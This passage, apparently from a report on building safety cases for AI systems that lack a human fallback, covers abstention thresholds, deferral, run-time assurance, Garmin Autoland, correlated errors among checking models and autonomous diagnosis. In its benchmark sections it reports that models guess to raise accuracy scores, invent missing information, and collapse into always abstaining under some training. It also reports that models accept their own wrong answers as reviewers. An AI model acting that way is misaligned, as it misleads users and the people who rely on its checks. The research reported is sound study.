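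|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for everyone | 240 | 100 | 800 | 1,140 |
| 0.5 for everyone | 240 | 300 | 400 | 940 |
| 0.9 if routine, 0.2 if urgent | 240 | 100 | 400 | 740 |

No single threshold can bring the total down to 740, because if the threshold is low enough for the system to treat the urgent patients, the system also treats the unclear routine ones, who would do better to wait. Basing the threshold on the average loss from abstaining, which is 1.7, doesn't help, because the resulting threshold of 0.83 gives the same total as 0.9.

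Separate thresholds work only if the system can tell which patients are urgent. If it mistakes half of the urgent patients for routine ones, it leaves them untreated and the total rises to 940, so the advantage over a single threshold of 0.5 disappears. The safety case therefore needs evidence of both how well the system recognises urgency and how well it chooses treatments.

Driverless cars have a similar problem if they stop whenever they are unsure, as when a blackout stalled robotaxis in traffic.

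### Alternatives to abstaining

A system often has more choices than acting and abstaining. For one of the urgent patients above, they might include:

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Leave the patient untreated | 8 |
| Treat the likelier illness at 60% confidence | 4 |
| Refer the patient to a distant hospital | 3 |
| Give a cautious treatment that helps with either illness but has side effects | 2 |
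| Do a quick test that costs 0.5 and raises confidence to 90%, then treat | 1.5 |

The test is the best choice if the result takes ten minutes. If it takes a day and the delay adds another 3, the total is 4.5, and the cautious treatment becomes the best choice. The hospital's figure also holds only if the hospital has room for the patient.

*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) gives a general rule that information is worth buying when the expected reduction in loss is greater than the fee. The value depends on who will use the information, because a source that corrects one decision-maker's mistakes may add little to another's judgement. A new test should therefore be evaluated with the AI that will read its result, since a test shown to help doctors may not help the AI.

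Reversible steps reduce the damage from mistakes. If an agent permanently deletes the wrong file, the damage is 10, but if it moves the file to a recycle bin, the damage might be only 0.2. With c at 0.1, the threshold falls from 0.99 to 0.5. This works only if someone notices the mistake before the bin is emptied.

In the eye clinic, abstaining is a particularly poor choice. If the software declines to judge a photograph and the patient goes home, a diseased eye goes untreated, just as it would after a wrong all-clear. Suppose a missed case does 10 times as much harm as a needless referral. An all-clear then does more harm on average than a referral when the chance of disease is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. The software should refer patients above that level, even though most patients near it are healthy. Tuberculosis screening programmes also choose a score threshold to suit local conditions.

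The right alternative depends on why the system is unsure. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) separates uncertainty in the question from the limits of a particular model. If a blood pressure reading is missing, a better model won't supply it, so the system should ask for it. If the model lacks the necessary medical knowledge, asking the patient more questions may not help, but another model might.

A bare "I don't know" therefore does little to help the person or system that handles the task next. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a small language model to abstain and then state what was missing. *EARS* (2026) points out that such methods usually rely on a user to supply the answer. In its setting, one AI agent works for another, so an agent that abstains has to explain why it stopped and what the coordinating agent can do next.

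### What the main methods guarantee

Developers who can't agree on the costs in Chow's rule can set a limit on errors instead. In selective classification, a system answers only some cases. Its coverage is the share it answers, and its selective risk is the error rate among those answers. A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage.

Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, produced such figures for a model that assigned 10,000 hospital stays to care pathways:

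| Confidence threshold | Share of cases answered | Accuracy on those cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 34.8% |
| 0.4 | 23% | 64.3% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 86.4% |
| 0.8 | 3% | 93.0% |
| 0.95 | 0.9% | 98.6% |

Doku would send the remaining cases to people for review. Without reviewers, a threshold of 0.8 would leave about 9,700 of the 10,000 stays with no decision, and an accuracy of 93% would not measure what happened to them.

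Doku also divided the stays into five bands by confidence, and the default outcome strongly affects which bands the model should act on. If a wrong decision carries a loss of 10 and abstaining a loss of 1, the model should act only on the 233 stays in its most confident band, where it is right 93.9% of the time. If the loss from abstaining is 4, it should act on the top three bands, which contain 1,526 stays. If that loss is 0.1, no band is accurate enough to act on.

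Raising the confidence threshold for answering doesn't always improve accuracy. Doku shows that it does so only if there is no "inversion zone", a band of cases on which the system is more accurate than on cases with higher confidence. A test on film ratings did not meet this condition. The model learned from older ratings, predicted later ones, and had more confidence where it had seen more ratings. Leaving out the least confident 10% of predictions reduced the typical error from 1.027 to 1.021 rating points, but leaving out 25% raised it to 1.035, worse than answering everything. Having many of a person's past ratings helps little once their taste has changed. The same approach worked when the difficulty was new users rather than the passage of time, and abstaining on 25% reduced the error from 1.057 to 1.012.

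Learning to defer trains a router that chooses who handles each case. For each possible recipient, the router estimates the expected harm from mistakes, adds the recipient's fee, and picks the lowest total. Abstention with a fixed penalty is a special case. The recipient is usually a human expert, but Mao notes that it can also be a larger AI model. Researchers have proved that some training methods approach the best possible routing as the data grow, but even the best routing can be unsafe if all the recipients perform poorly. The router is trained on the recipients' past performance, so if an expert leaves or a supplier changes the larger model, it will keep sending cases to that recipient until someone changes the router.

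Conformal risk control sets a limit on a particular kind of error without requiring the model's confidence to be calibrated. Suppose the eye clinic wants to miss no more than 5% of patients with the disease. The developer collects 200 photographs of diseased eyes that the software has never seen and counts how many it would miss at each possible threshold. If it misses k of them, the method requires:

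(k + 1)/(200 + 1) ≤ 0.05

The developer must therefore choose a threshold at which the software misses no more than 9 of the 200. The extra 1 allows for the chance that the software misses the disease in the next patient. The probability of missing the next patient with the disease is then at most 5%, averaged over all the sets of 200 photographs that the developer might have collected.

This guarantee requires the new cases to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that the next patient could have swapped places with any of the 200 without changing the probabilities. A new camera can break this condition immediately. Even when the condition holds, the average can hide poor performance for some groups, such as patients with cataracts.

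An average across everyone can hide even more. Singh and colleagues studied conformal prediction, a related method that gives a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. Across 15 datasets, the standard version sometimes met its overall target while including the right answer for less than 1% of rare cases. Calibrating separately for rare and common cases raised the figure for rare cases by an average of 61.7 percentage points. But when the set contains both "diseased" and "healthy", or neither, Singh and colleagues send the case to a human expert. A clinic without an expert needs another rule, such as referring all these patients, and must count the extra referrals.

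| Method | What it offers | What can break it | Who receives the other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule | The lowest expected cost | Miscalibrated confidence or a wrong estimate of c | Nobody in particular, but c must reflect what happens to them |
| Selective classification | A limit on errors among the answered cases, if the developer calibrates for one | New cases that differ from the test cases | Unspecified |
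| Learning to defer | Routing that approaches the best available as data grow | A change in the cases or in a recipient's performance | Usually a human expert, sometimes another model |
| Conformal risk control | A limit on the average of a chosen error | New cases that are not exchangeable with the old ones | Unspecified, though many uses send unclear cases to a person |

### Inputs unlike the training data

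All these methods are weakest on unfamiliar inputs, because a model can be confident and wrong about something it has never seen. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews ways of detecting such inputs and gives the example of a car that reads traffic signs in Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the car's operating domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the model may have seen too few examples to learn it. The model may also fail to learn a sign that had enough examples in the data, because of how its developers trained it.

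A check of the operating domain would catch only the Chinese sign. The eye clinic's software could confirm that a patient is an adult with diabetes and still receive a photograph of a rare condition that barely appeared in its training data. The safety case therefore needs evidence about what the model has learned as well as where the clinic may use it.

Some changes are visible only across many inputs. If the clinic camera's photographs slowly get darker, no single one may look unusual, but this month's average brightness will differ from last year's. Hodge and colleagues list faults of this kind, including blurred cameras and software that expects Celsius but receives Fahrenheit. They also call for a plan for responding to a monitor's alerts. In the clinic, the plan might be to refer every patient to the hospital until someone replaces the camera, if the hospital can cope.

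False alarms do more harm when nobody takes over. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 photographs are unfamiliar, and a detector finds 9 of them but also flags 5% of the ordinary ones. It will flag about 59 photographs, including about 50 that the software could have assessed as usual. A specialist could review those 50 in an afternoon. Without one, the clinic has to send those patients to hospital or send them home without a result.

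Training a second model to predict where the first will fail may not solve the problem. Doku tried this with the film ratings. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect prediction, the second model scored about 0.71 on the data it had learned from and between 0.61 and 0.62 on new data. Disagreement between several models was a better warning. When the system left out the 25% of predictions on which five versions of the ratings model disagreed most, the typical error fell from 1.024 to 1.001, even though tastes had changed.

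### Do language models abstain when they should?

Language models have a poor record of abstaining when they should, though much of the detailed evidence comes from models that are now old. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions without a definite answer, such as how much prednisone to give a dog on 5 mg per kilogram when the dog's weight isn't stated. Results ranged from near-perfect on one set of questions to almost no correct abstentions on MediQ, a medical set. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the versions without it, and often made up the missing information.

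Newer work suggests that better general ability still doesn't guarantee better abstention. *Abstain-R1* found that larger models and stronger reasoners did not consistently handle unanswerable questions better, while its own small model did well because it was trained for the task. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports another training method that improves abstention. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on concepts that don't exist and finds that their behaviour predicts well how they behave on rare real concepts. This could help a developer who can't collect enough real questions about a rare disease.

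Part of the problem may be that models don't act on their uncertainty. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but often fail to abstain when it isn't. Confidence is also an incomplete signal. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), it separated right answers from the rest but barely separated wrong answers to answerable questions from answers to unanswerable ones. A confidence threshold therefore can't show whether the system should try a better model or ask for more information.

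*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a model loses nothing by guessing and may gain a point. The paper proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. This is Chow's rule in another form. The thresholds of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.99 in the earlier cases correspond to penalties of 1.5, 9 and 99 points.

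*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of this work, shows how accuracy scores can reward guessing over abstaining. On a test of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher for accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained. The paper also reports a test in which four leading models answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. The method reduced errors in all four but also reduced accuracy, so a developer seeking the highest accuracy score would have had a reason not to use it.

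More recent results come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Its AA-Omniscience index adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives nothing for abstaining. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and an index score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and left about 10% without a full answer. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the index with 54 despite its lower accuracy, so it must have made fewer errors. But a one-point penalty rewards answering whenever confidence is above 50%, and that threshold is too low for all three of the earlier cases. A safety case would need results at the threshold the deployment will use.

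### Training a model to fall back

Developers can also reward a model for falling back safely. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and a value in between for a fallback such as "I don't know". With a fallback reward of 0.8, attempting a problem is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 80%. On problems from a hard mathematics competition, a small model's error rate was 79.1% without a fallback reward and 8.9% with a reward of 0.8. Its success rate was only 3.1 percentage points lower with the 0.8 reward.

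These figures also imply that the cautious model declined at least 73% of the problems and was right on no more than about two-thirds of those it attempted. It was still overconfident, because the reward called for at least 80% accuracy on the problems it attempted. In medicine, nobody could call this result safe without knowing what happened to the cases the model declined.

Simpler training methods often failed. In a maze with a goal that was hard to reach and a safe square that was easy to reach, two standard methods soon taught the system to go to the safe square every time. The same happened in Minesweeper, where one model finished with no errors and no successes, a result that would have met any error budget that didn't count abstentions. Arora and colleagues avoided this by changing the training objective to keep a strong incentive to succeed even when success is rare. In Minesweeper,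 their method raised the success rate from 67.4% to 77.4% and reduced errors from 17.0% to 6.0%. They did not test coding agents or other long tasks.

A system can also recognise a case correctly and still fail to use its fallback. In *Lost in the Fallback*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested small models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as which department should handle a request. On 329 questions that one model could classify correctly, it chose the right category 97.9% of the time when that category was on the list. When the category was missing and the model should have chosen "Other", it did so only 23.1% of the time.

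The wording of the instructions also mattered. On the full set of 500 questions, the same model chose "Other" correctly 59.4% of the time when the instructions listed what belonged there, but 22.6% when they listed what didn't, although both versions described the same rule. In another test, four models received estimates of their own quality, a slower model's quality and the extra cost of using it. None could reliably both answer and defer when they should. Two made no mistakes once the researchers did the arithmetic for them.

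This suggests letting the model classify the case and having ordinary software apply the threshold. Xie and colleagues tested a similar split, in which the model named the category and a fixed rule chose the option. The share of questions handled correctly both when the category was listed and when it was not rose from 21.0% to 65.8%. But classification mistakes still wrongly sent 22.8% of questions to "Other". If nobody handles the cases sent to "Other", the error budget has to include the harm to people whose cases the system sent there by mistake.

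## What can take the place of a human fallback?

Some situations that an AI system can't handle don't need a person. A simple program might take over the controls, a laboratory test might settle the question, or a second AI might catch the first one's mistake. Each stops only certain errors and depends on assumptions that the safety case has to support.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

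Control engineers sometimes use the Simplex architecture, which pairs a complex, high-performing controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that they can. The complex controller normally runs the machine. A decision module monitors the machine's state and switches to the simple safety controller before the machine reaches a state it couldn't recover from.

Suppose an AI drives a warehouse robot at up to 3 metres per second. The safety controller only brakes, and it slows the robot by 2 metres per second every second, so the robot needs 3²/(2 × 2) = 2.25 metres to stop from top speed. If switching from the AI to the safety controller takes a tenth of a second, the robot travels another 0.3 metres. At top speed, the module must switch while the nearest obstacle is at least 2.55 metres away. This distance is enough whatever the AI does, so the developer has to prove something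 about the brakes rather than the neural network.

The proof holds only if its assumptions are true. On a wet floor that halves the braking, the robot needs 4.8 metres to stop, so it will crash if the module still switches to the safety controller at 2.55 metres. If the AI and the module rely on the same camera and the camera misses a glass door, neither will stop the robot. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, and that the safety controller and decision module must run correctly. If all three run on one computer, a single system crash can disable them all.

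Run-time assurance means monitoring a system in use and overriding it before it breaks a safety limit. ASTM F3269, an industry standard, covers its use for complex functions in aircraft. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two approaches. In the first, most of the proof of safety rests on the monitor, the backup and the switch between the main system and the backup. The second doesn't require a verified backup, because the system checks the backup's plans as it runs and can always return to the last safe one. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) takes the second approach. In one of its case studies, the architecture provably kept groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks from colliding, even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

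*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes Simplex for machines that contain large general-purpose AI models, partly because complete verification of realistic systems of this kind isn't yet possible. But both Simplex and complete verification need a definition of safety that a program can calculate from measurements. A program can calculate the distance to an obstacle this way, but an eye clinic needs an AI because no simple program can determine whether a retina is diseased.

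### Garmin's emergency landing system

Garmin's Autoland lands a small aircraft when nobody on board can. Franklin (2021) writes in *Emergency Autoland*, an article for Europe's aviation regulator, that without the system, an aircraft whose pilot has collapsed would keep flying, either uncontrolled or along its programmed route, until it ran out of fuel. That outcome is so bad that even an imperfect landing system could save lives.

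FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* lists three triggers. A pilot or passenger can press a button. The system can also detect erratic flying, steady the aircraft and check whether the pilot responds. The third trigger follows an automatic emergency descent, which begins when cabin pressure is abnormally low. If nobody responds after the descent, Autoland takes over. It then works through these steps:

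1. It sets the aircraft's transponder to the emergency code and broadcasts a Mayday call.
2. It chooses an airport by weather, wind, runway length and other factors, from those with a published satellite-guided approach.
3. It announces the airport, runway and arrival time 25 seconds after activation, which gives controllers time to move other aircraft.
4. It flies there, avoiding known terrain, obstacles and significant weather, and tells the passengers what it is about to do.
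5. It lands, brakes to a stop, shuts down the engine and warns by radio that the aircraft is blocking the runway.

Autoland can't see other aircraft, follow controllers' instructions or check for notices that a runway is closed. If it loses the GPS signal, it flies straight ahead until the signal returns. Franklin adds that mechanical faults, lack of fuel or a passenger's feet on the pedals may keep it from working. People on the ground therefore still do part of the pilot's job, and a safety case for Autoland has to include them.

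Autoland first handled an emergency from start to finish on 20 December 2025. FlightGlobal reports that a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers had left Aspen, Colorado, and was climbing through 23,000 feet when it suddenly lost cabin pressure. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and the emergency descent and Autoland systems engaged automatically. The aircraft was in cloud and ice above mountains, so the pilots left Autoland on and watched it land safely near Denver.

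The pilots were conscious throughout and ready to take over, so the flight didn't test Autoland without a human fallback. The system also reported to controllers that the pilot was incapacitated, and ABC News at first repeated this, according to a correction to *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system* (Sweeney and Ali, 2025). Autoland apparently couldn't distinguish pilots who were unable to fly from pilots who had chosen not to intervene. The mistake was a cautious one and did no harm here.

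By October 2026, Autoland was on more than 2,500 aircraft but still had only one recorded real-world activation (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*). One success in one attempt shows with 95% confidence only that the system works more than 5% of the time, so nearly all the evidence for a rarely used fallback has to come from deliberate tests. Franklin describes a test in which a Daher TBM 940 landed, stopped and shut down without any pilot action.

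### Reversible actions, physical tests and formal checkers

A developer can also limit an AI to actions that someone can undo. A bank might let an agent make payments that take effect only after 24 hours, so that customers can cancel mistaken ones. If customers notice and cancel 60% of the mistaken payments in time, the delay works like a check that catches 60% of them, though it doesn't make mistakes rarer.

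Some actions only look reversible. An agent can take down a web page it published by mistake, but not the copies other people have made. Small steps can also add up to a permanent loss, as when an agent overwrites a company's backups one by one. The agent must also be unable to shorten the delay or delete the backups.

Physical tests can catch errors that nobody would notice by reading the output. If an AI designs a new alloy for a bracket, an engineer can pull a sample until it breaks. In the prescription service, a blood test could show that a patient's kidneys are failing even if her records don't mention it. These tests don't depend on the AI's training data, so their errors will usually have different causes from the AI's. But an alloy that does well in a pull test may still crack after a year of vibration, and a kidney test won't reveal a pregnancy. If the AI chooses the test, a wrong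 diagnosis may lead it to order one that can't reveal the mistake.

A formal checker is a program that confirms that each step of a mathematical proof follows from the earlier ones. With a suitable proof, it can establish that software meets its specification for every possible input, which testing usually can't do. Suppose an AI writes the software for an insulin pump, along with a proof that the pump never delivers more than 10 units in an hour. If the checker is correct and accepts the proof, people can trust the code to keep to that limit without reading it. But 10 units may be far too much for a small child, and the checker can't detect this because it compares the code only with the specification. Machine-checked mathematics likewise depends on someone stating the right theorem. The eye clinic can't use a formal checker because nobody has a formal definition of a diseased retina.

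### Do two checks multiply the protection?

A second AI model is the most widely usable substitute for a human fallback because it can review outputs that have neither a formal specification nor a quick test. However, its value is easy to overestimate.

Like the two systems that erred on the same hard cases, two checks may miss the same errors. If each catches 90% of dangerous errors, multiplying the shares they miss gives 1%, but the true figure depends on how many of the first one's misses the second catches:

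| Share of the first check's misses that the second catches | Errors that pass both |
|---|---|
| 90% (independent checks) | 1% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 20% | 8% |
| 0% (identical blind spots) | 10% |

Two checks can also catch more errors together than two independent checks would if the second is strongest where the first is weakest. But a developer has to design for that and measure it.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Leveson is a safety engineer who later criticised safety cases. For the experiment, 27 students at two universities separately wrote the same program, which used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million random inputs.

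Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. Instead, they did so on 1,255, including two on which eight programs failed. The shared mistakes were subtle. For example, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The shared faults examined in the first analysis all involved programs from both universities, so keeping the teams apart had not been enough to prevent them.

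Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. Of a million inputs, 429 made two or more of the 48 programs fail, compared with an expected 115. Many agents had made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle that passes through three points instead of the required smallest circle that contains them.

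Majority votes among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Most of this gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average program would have failed about 173 times, so voting did much less to correct the mistakes that programs shared.

### How often do language models make the same mistake?

Comparing two models' answers can't reveal an error if both give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option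 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

Recent, more accurate models also share many errors. *FinGREAT* (2026) tested models on classifying 483 passages from financial documents. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were equally accurate. Of the 43 passages that at least one of them got wrong, both got 27 wrong, so each made 35 errors. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared only two or three. When one was wrong, the other was right in only 8 of 35 cases (23%), although each was right on about 93% of passages overall. Some of the shared errors may come from ambiguous passages, and if the models gave different wrong answers, their disagreement would still reveal a problem. But a developer who assumed that the second model would catch 93% of the first model's errors would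 be greatly overestimating it.

Choosing a model from another company may not help much. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independence would predict. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they err on exactly the same cases. If two checks each miss a share m of errors and their misses have a correlation of r, the share that passes both is:

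m² + r × m × (1 − m)

With m at 0.1 and r at 0.56, about 6% of errors pass both checks instead of 1%. Judging responses is a different task from catching dangerous errors, so the figure for a given deployment could be higher or lower.

Hossain and colleagues found much less overlap between these leading models and small open-weight ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time. A vote that combined both kinds was less accurate than the three leading models alone on one dataset (91.5% against 93.3%) and more accurate on another (71.3% against 68.0%). So a weak model can be a useful second check, but its independence doesn't guarantee that it will be.

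Adding more models has limits too. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and every model was wrong on 17 of them. Even a perfect method of choosing among the models' answers would fail on those 5.2%. Estimates based on how often pairs of models erred together predicted only about 2%, so a developer who uses three or more checks has to measure how often all of them fail at once. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found that voting among five AI-written versions of a program raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the gain expected if the versions had failed independently. When one model had written all the versions, the gain was under 30% of what independent failures would have given.

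Having a model review its own work is probably worse than having a different model review it. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), which tested models on questions about medical images, every model accepted its own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in software documents and code. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. The different model may have just been a better reviewer. Even with its help, the reviews missed more than 40% of the errors.

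### When a safety case can credit a substitute

| Substitute | Condition for crediting it |
|---|---|
| Simple backup controller | The developer has shown that it keeps the machine safe from every state in which it may take over, and that no single fault can disable both it and the AI. |
| Reversible actions | Trials show what share of errors someone notices and undoes in time. The credit is limited to that share, and the AI can't disable the undo. |
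| Physical or laboratory test | The developer has measured how often the test misses the AI's kinds of error. The result arrives before the harm, and a rule set in advance decides which results block the action. |
| Second AI model | The developer has measured its catch rate on errors that got past the other checks, and repeats the measurement when either model changes. |
| Formal checker | Domain experts have confirmed that the specification rules out the hazard. The credit covers only what the proof establishes. |

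Showing that a second model catches the dangerous errors a first check misses takes a lot of testing. To show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90% of them, the developer would have to see it catch 29 in a row. If the first check misses one error in ten, finding 29 misses takes about 290 dangerous errors. An AI that makes such errors in 1% of cases would produce that many in about 29,000 cases. Planting errors is quicker, but planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

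Even this method doesn't work for systems that must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such low failure rates. Suppose two systems each fail once in 100,000 cases. If they were independent, they would fail together once in 10 billion cases, but by the rule of three, it would take about 30 billion cases without a joint failure to show this. A developer who can test only 3 million cases, and sees no joint failure, can claim that the pair fails together less than once in a million cases, a bound 10,000 times weaker than the rate calculated by assuming independence.

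## What has happened where software triages or diagnoses without a clinician?

Automated external defibrillators have made life-and-death decisions without an expert for decades. When someone collapses, a bystander sticks two pads on the person's chest, and the device analyses the heart's rhythm to determine whether a shock would help. A shock can stop ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, but it does nothing for a heart with no electrical activity. On many models, the bystander has to press a button to deliver the shock, but they can't check the device's decision because they can't read the rhythm.

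The American Heart Association's 1997 recommendations set a different accuracy goal for each rhythm:

| Rhythm | Right decision | Accuracy goal | Fewest test recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse ventricular fibrillation | Shock | Over 90% | 200 |
| Rapid ventricular tachycardia | Shock | Over 75% | 50 |
| Normal rhythm | No shock | Over 99% | 100 |
| No electrical activity | No shock | Over 95% | 100 |

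An automated defibrillator is allowed to miss almost one case of fibrillation in ten, but it must wrongly shock fewer than one normal rhythm in a hundred. The limit on wrong shocks is stricter, even though untreated fibrillation kills, because a wrong shock can't be undone and can trigger fibrillation in a heart that was beating. After a miss, the bystander continues chest compressions and the device analyses the rhythm again about two minutes later. The second analysis may catch the fibrillation, although the device may well misread the same rhythm again.

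The required tests are small. By the rule of three, 100 normal recordings without a wrong shock show only that the device would shock fewer than 3 in 100 normal rhythms. Much of the remaining protection comes from limits on when the device is used. Instructions tell bystanders to use it only on someone who is unresponsive and not breathing normally, so it should rarely be used on someone with a normal rhythm. The safety argument still depends on a person's judgement, but it is one that most people can make.

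### The first autonomous diagnosis

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, the first AI to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the result. It does the same job as the software in the hypothetical eye clinic, and recommends that patients it clears be screened again in a year.

The authorisation followed a trial of 900 patients in primary-care offices. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives the trial's main results as 87.2% sensitivity, 90.7% specificity and gradable images for 96.1% of patients. The software therefore missed about one in eight people with the disease. Next year's screening may catch a missed case, but only if the patient comes back.

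The sensitivity figure doesn't include patients whose photographs the software couldn't grade. Clinics usually retake these photographs, using drops to widen the pupils if necessary. If that fails, they should refer the patient to a specialist. This works well when 4 patients in 100 have ungradable photographs, as in the trial. But *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (Hanhart, Celi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12% to 43% of images are ungradable when staff use cameras designed to work without the drops, compared with 3.4% when they widen the pupils.

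The difference matters a great deal to a clinic with few specialists nearby. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, the software is as accurate as in the trial, and the disease is equally common among patients with ungradable photographs:

| Share of patients ungradable | Total referrals if the clinic refers them | Diseased patients missed if it refers them | Diseased patients missed if it sends them home |
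|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9% | 203 | 12 | 16 |
| 30% | 420 | 9 | 39 |

If the clinic sends home the 30% whose photographs can't be graded, it finds only 61 of the 100 people with the disease, even though the software's official sensitivity is 87.2%. The true figure could be lower, because cataracts and small pupils often make photographs ungradable, and patients with them may also have more eye disease. A safety case should therefore count everyone screened, including those with ungradable photographs.

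The maker of IDx-DR accepts contractual liability for diagnostic errors. Hanhart and colleagues call this exceptional, because most AI vendors disclaim liability and leave it with doctors who had little say in how the software works. But this liability may not cover patients whose photographs were ungradable, or who were referred but never got an appointment.

Results outside the original trial are encouraging but incomplete. Hanhart and colleagues report that another system had 91.4% sensitivity and 95.4% specificity across 7,651 examinations in a Thai national programme where specialists also read the photographs. In a randomised trial among young people with diabetes, every participant offered autonomous screening completed it. However, most studies measure whether the software agrees with expert graders, and few measure whether patients keep their sight.

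### Tuberculosis and the choice of threshold

Tuberculosis programmes often have X-ray machines but too few people who can read the images. The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends software as an alternative to human readers when screening people aged 15 or over, but not children, whose disease often looks different on an X-ray. *Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the recommendation is conditional and rests on low-certainty evidence, and that the WHO asks each programme to set its own threshold. The software doesn't make the diagnosis, which a laboratory test has to confirm, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues, 2026).

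The software scores each X-ray for tuberculosis, and anyone above the threshold is asked for a sputum sample for laboratory testing. A negative laboratory result usually saves a healthy person from needless treatment. But someone with tuberculosis who scores below the threshold isn't asked for a sample, so the laboratory can't catch the error. Most of the safety argument therefore depends on where the programme sets the threshold.

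Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, screened 52,835 people in Uganda with software that scores X-rays from 0 to 1. They estimated 79.1% sensitivity and 94.8% specificity at the maker's threshold of 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 changed these figures to 89.9% and 83.6%. If 80 of every 10,000 people screened have tuberculosis, roughly what the study implies, the results look like this:

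| Threshold | Laboratory tests | People with tuberculosis found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 580 | 63 | 17 |
| 0.1 | about 1,700 | 72 | 8 |

The lower threshold finds 9 more people but needs about 1,120 more tests. A programme with enough tests should probably use it. If its laboratory can handle only 600, the extra samples will delay everyone's results, and some patients may move away before theirs arrive.

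Sung and colleagues did no laboratory tests on people who scored below 0.1, so these sensitivity figures depend on their assumption that 0.1% of those people had tuberculosis. If the true figure were 0.3%, the estimated national rate, sensitivity at the lower threshold would be 74.5% instead of 89.9%. Chen and colleagues recommend that programmes test everyone during validation, or at least a random sample of the people the software clears. Without those tests, a safety case has no direct evidence of how often the software clears people who have tuberculosis.

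Sung and colleagues also tried separate thresholds by age and sex. Tuberculosis was about four times as common among the men as among the women, and older people had more lung abnormalities from other causes. For each group, the researchers chose the score at which about 2% of people would test positive: 0.47 for men under 40, 0.53 for older men, 0.52 for women under 40 and 0.89 for older women. At the same specificity of 96.1%, sensitivity was 76.9% with these thresholds and 75.0% with a single threshold of 0.65.

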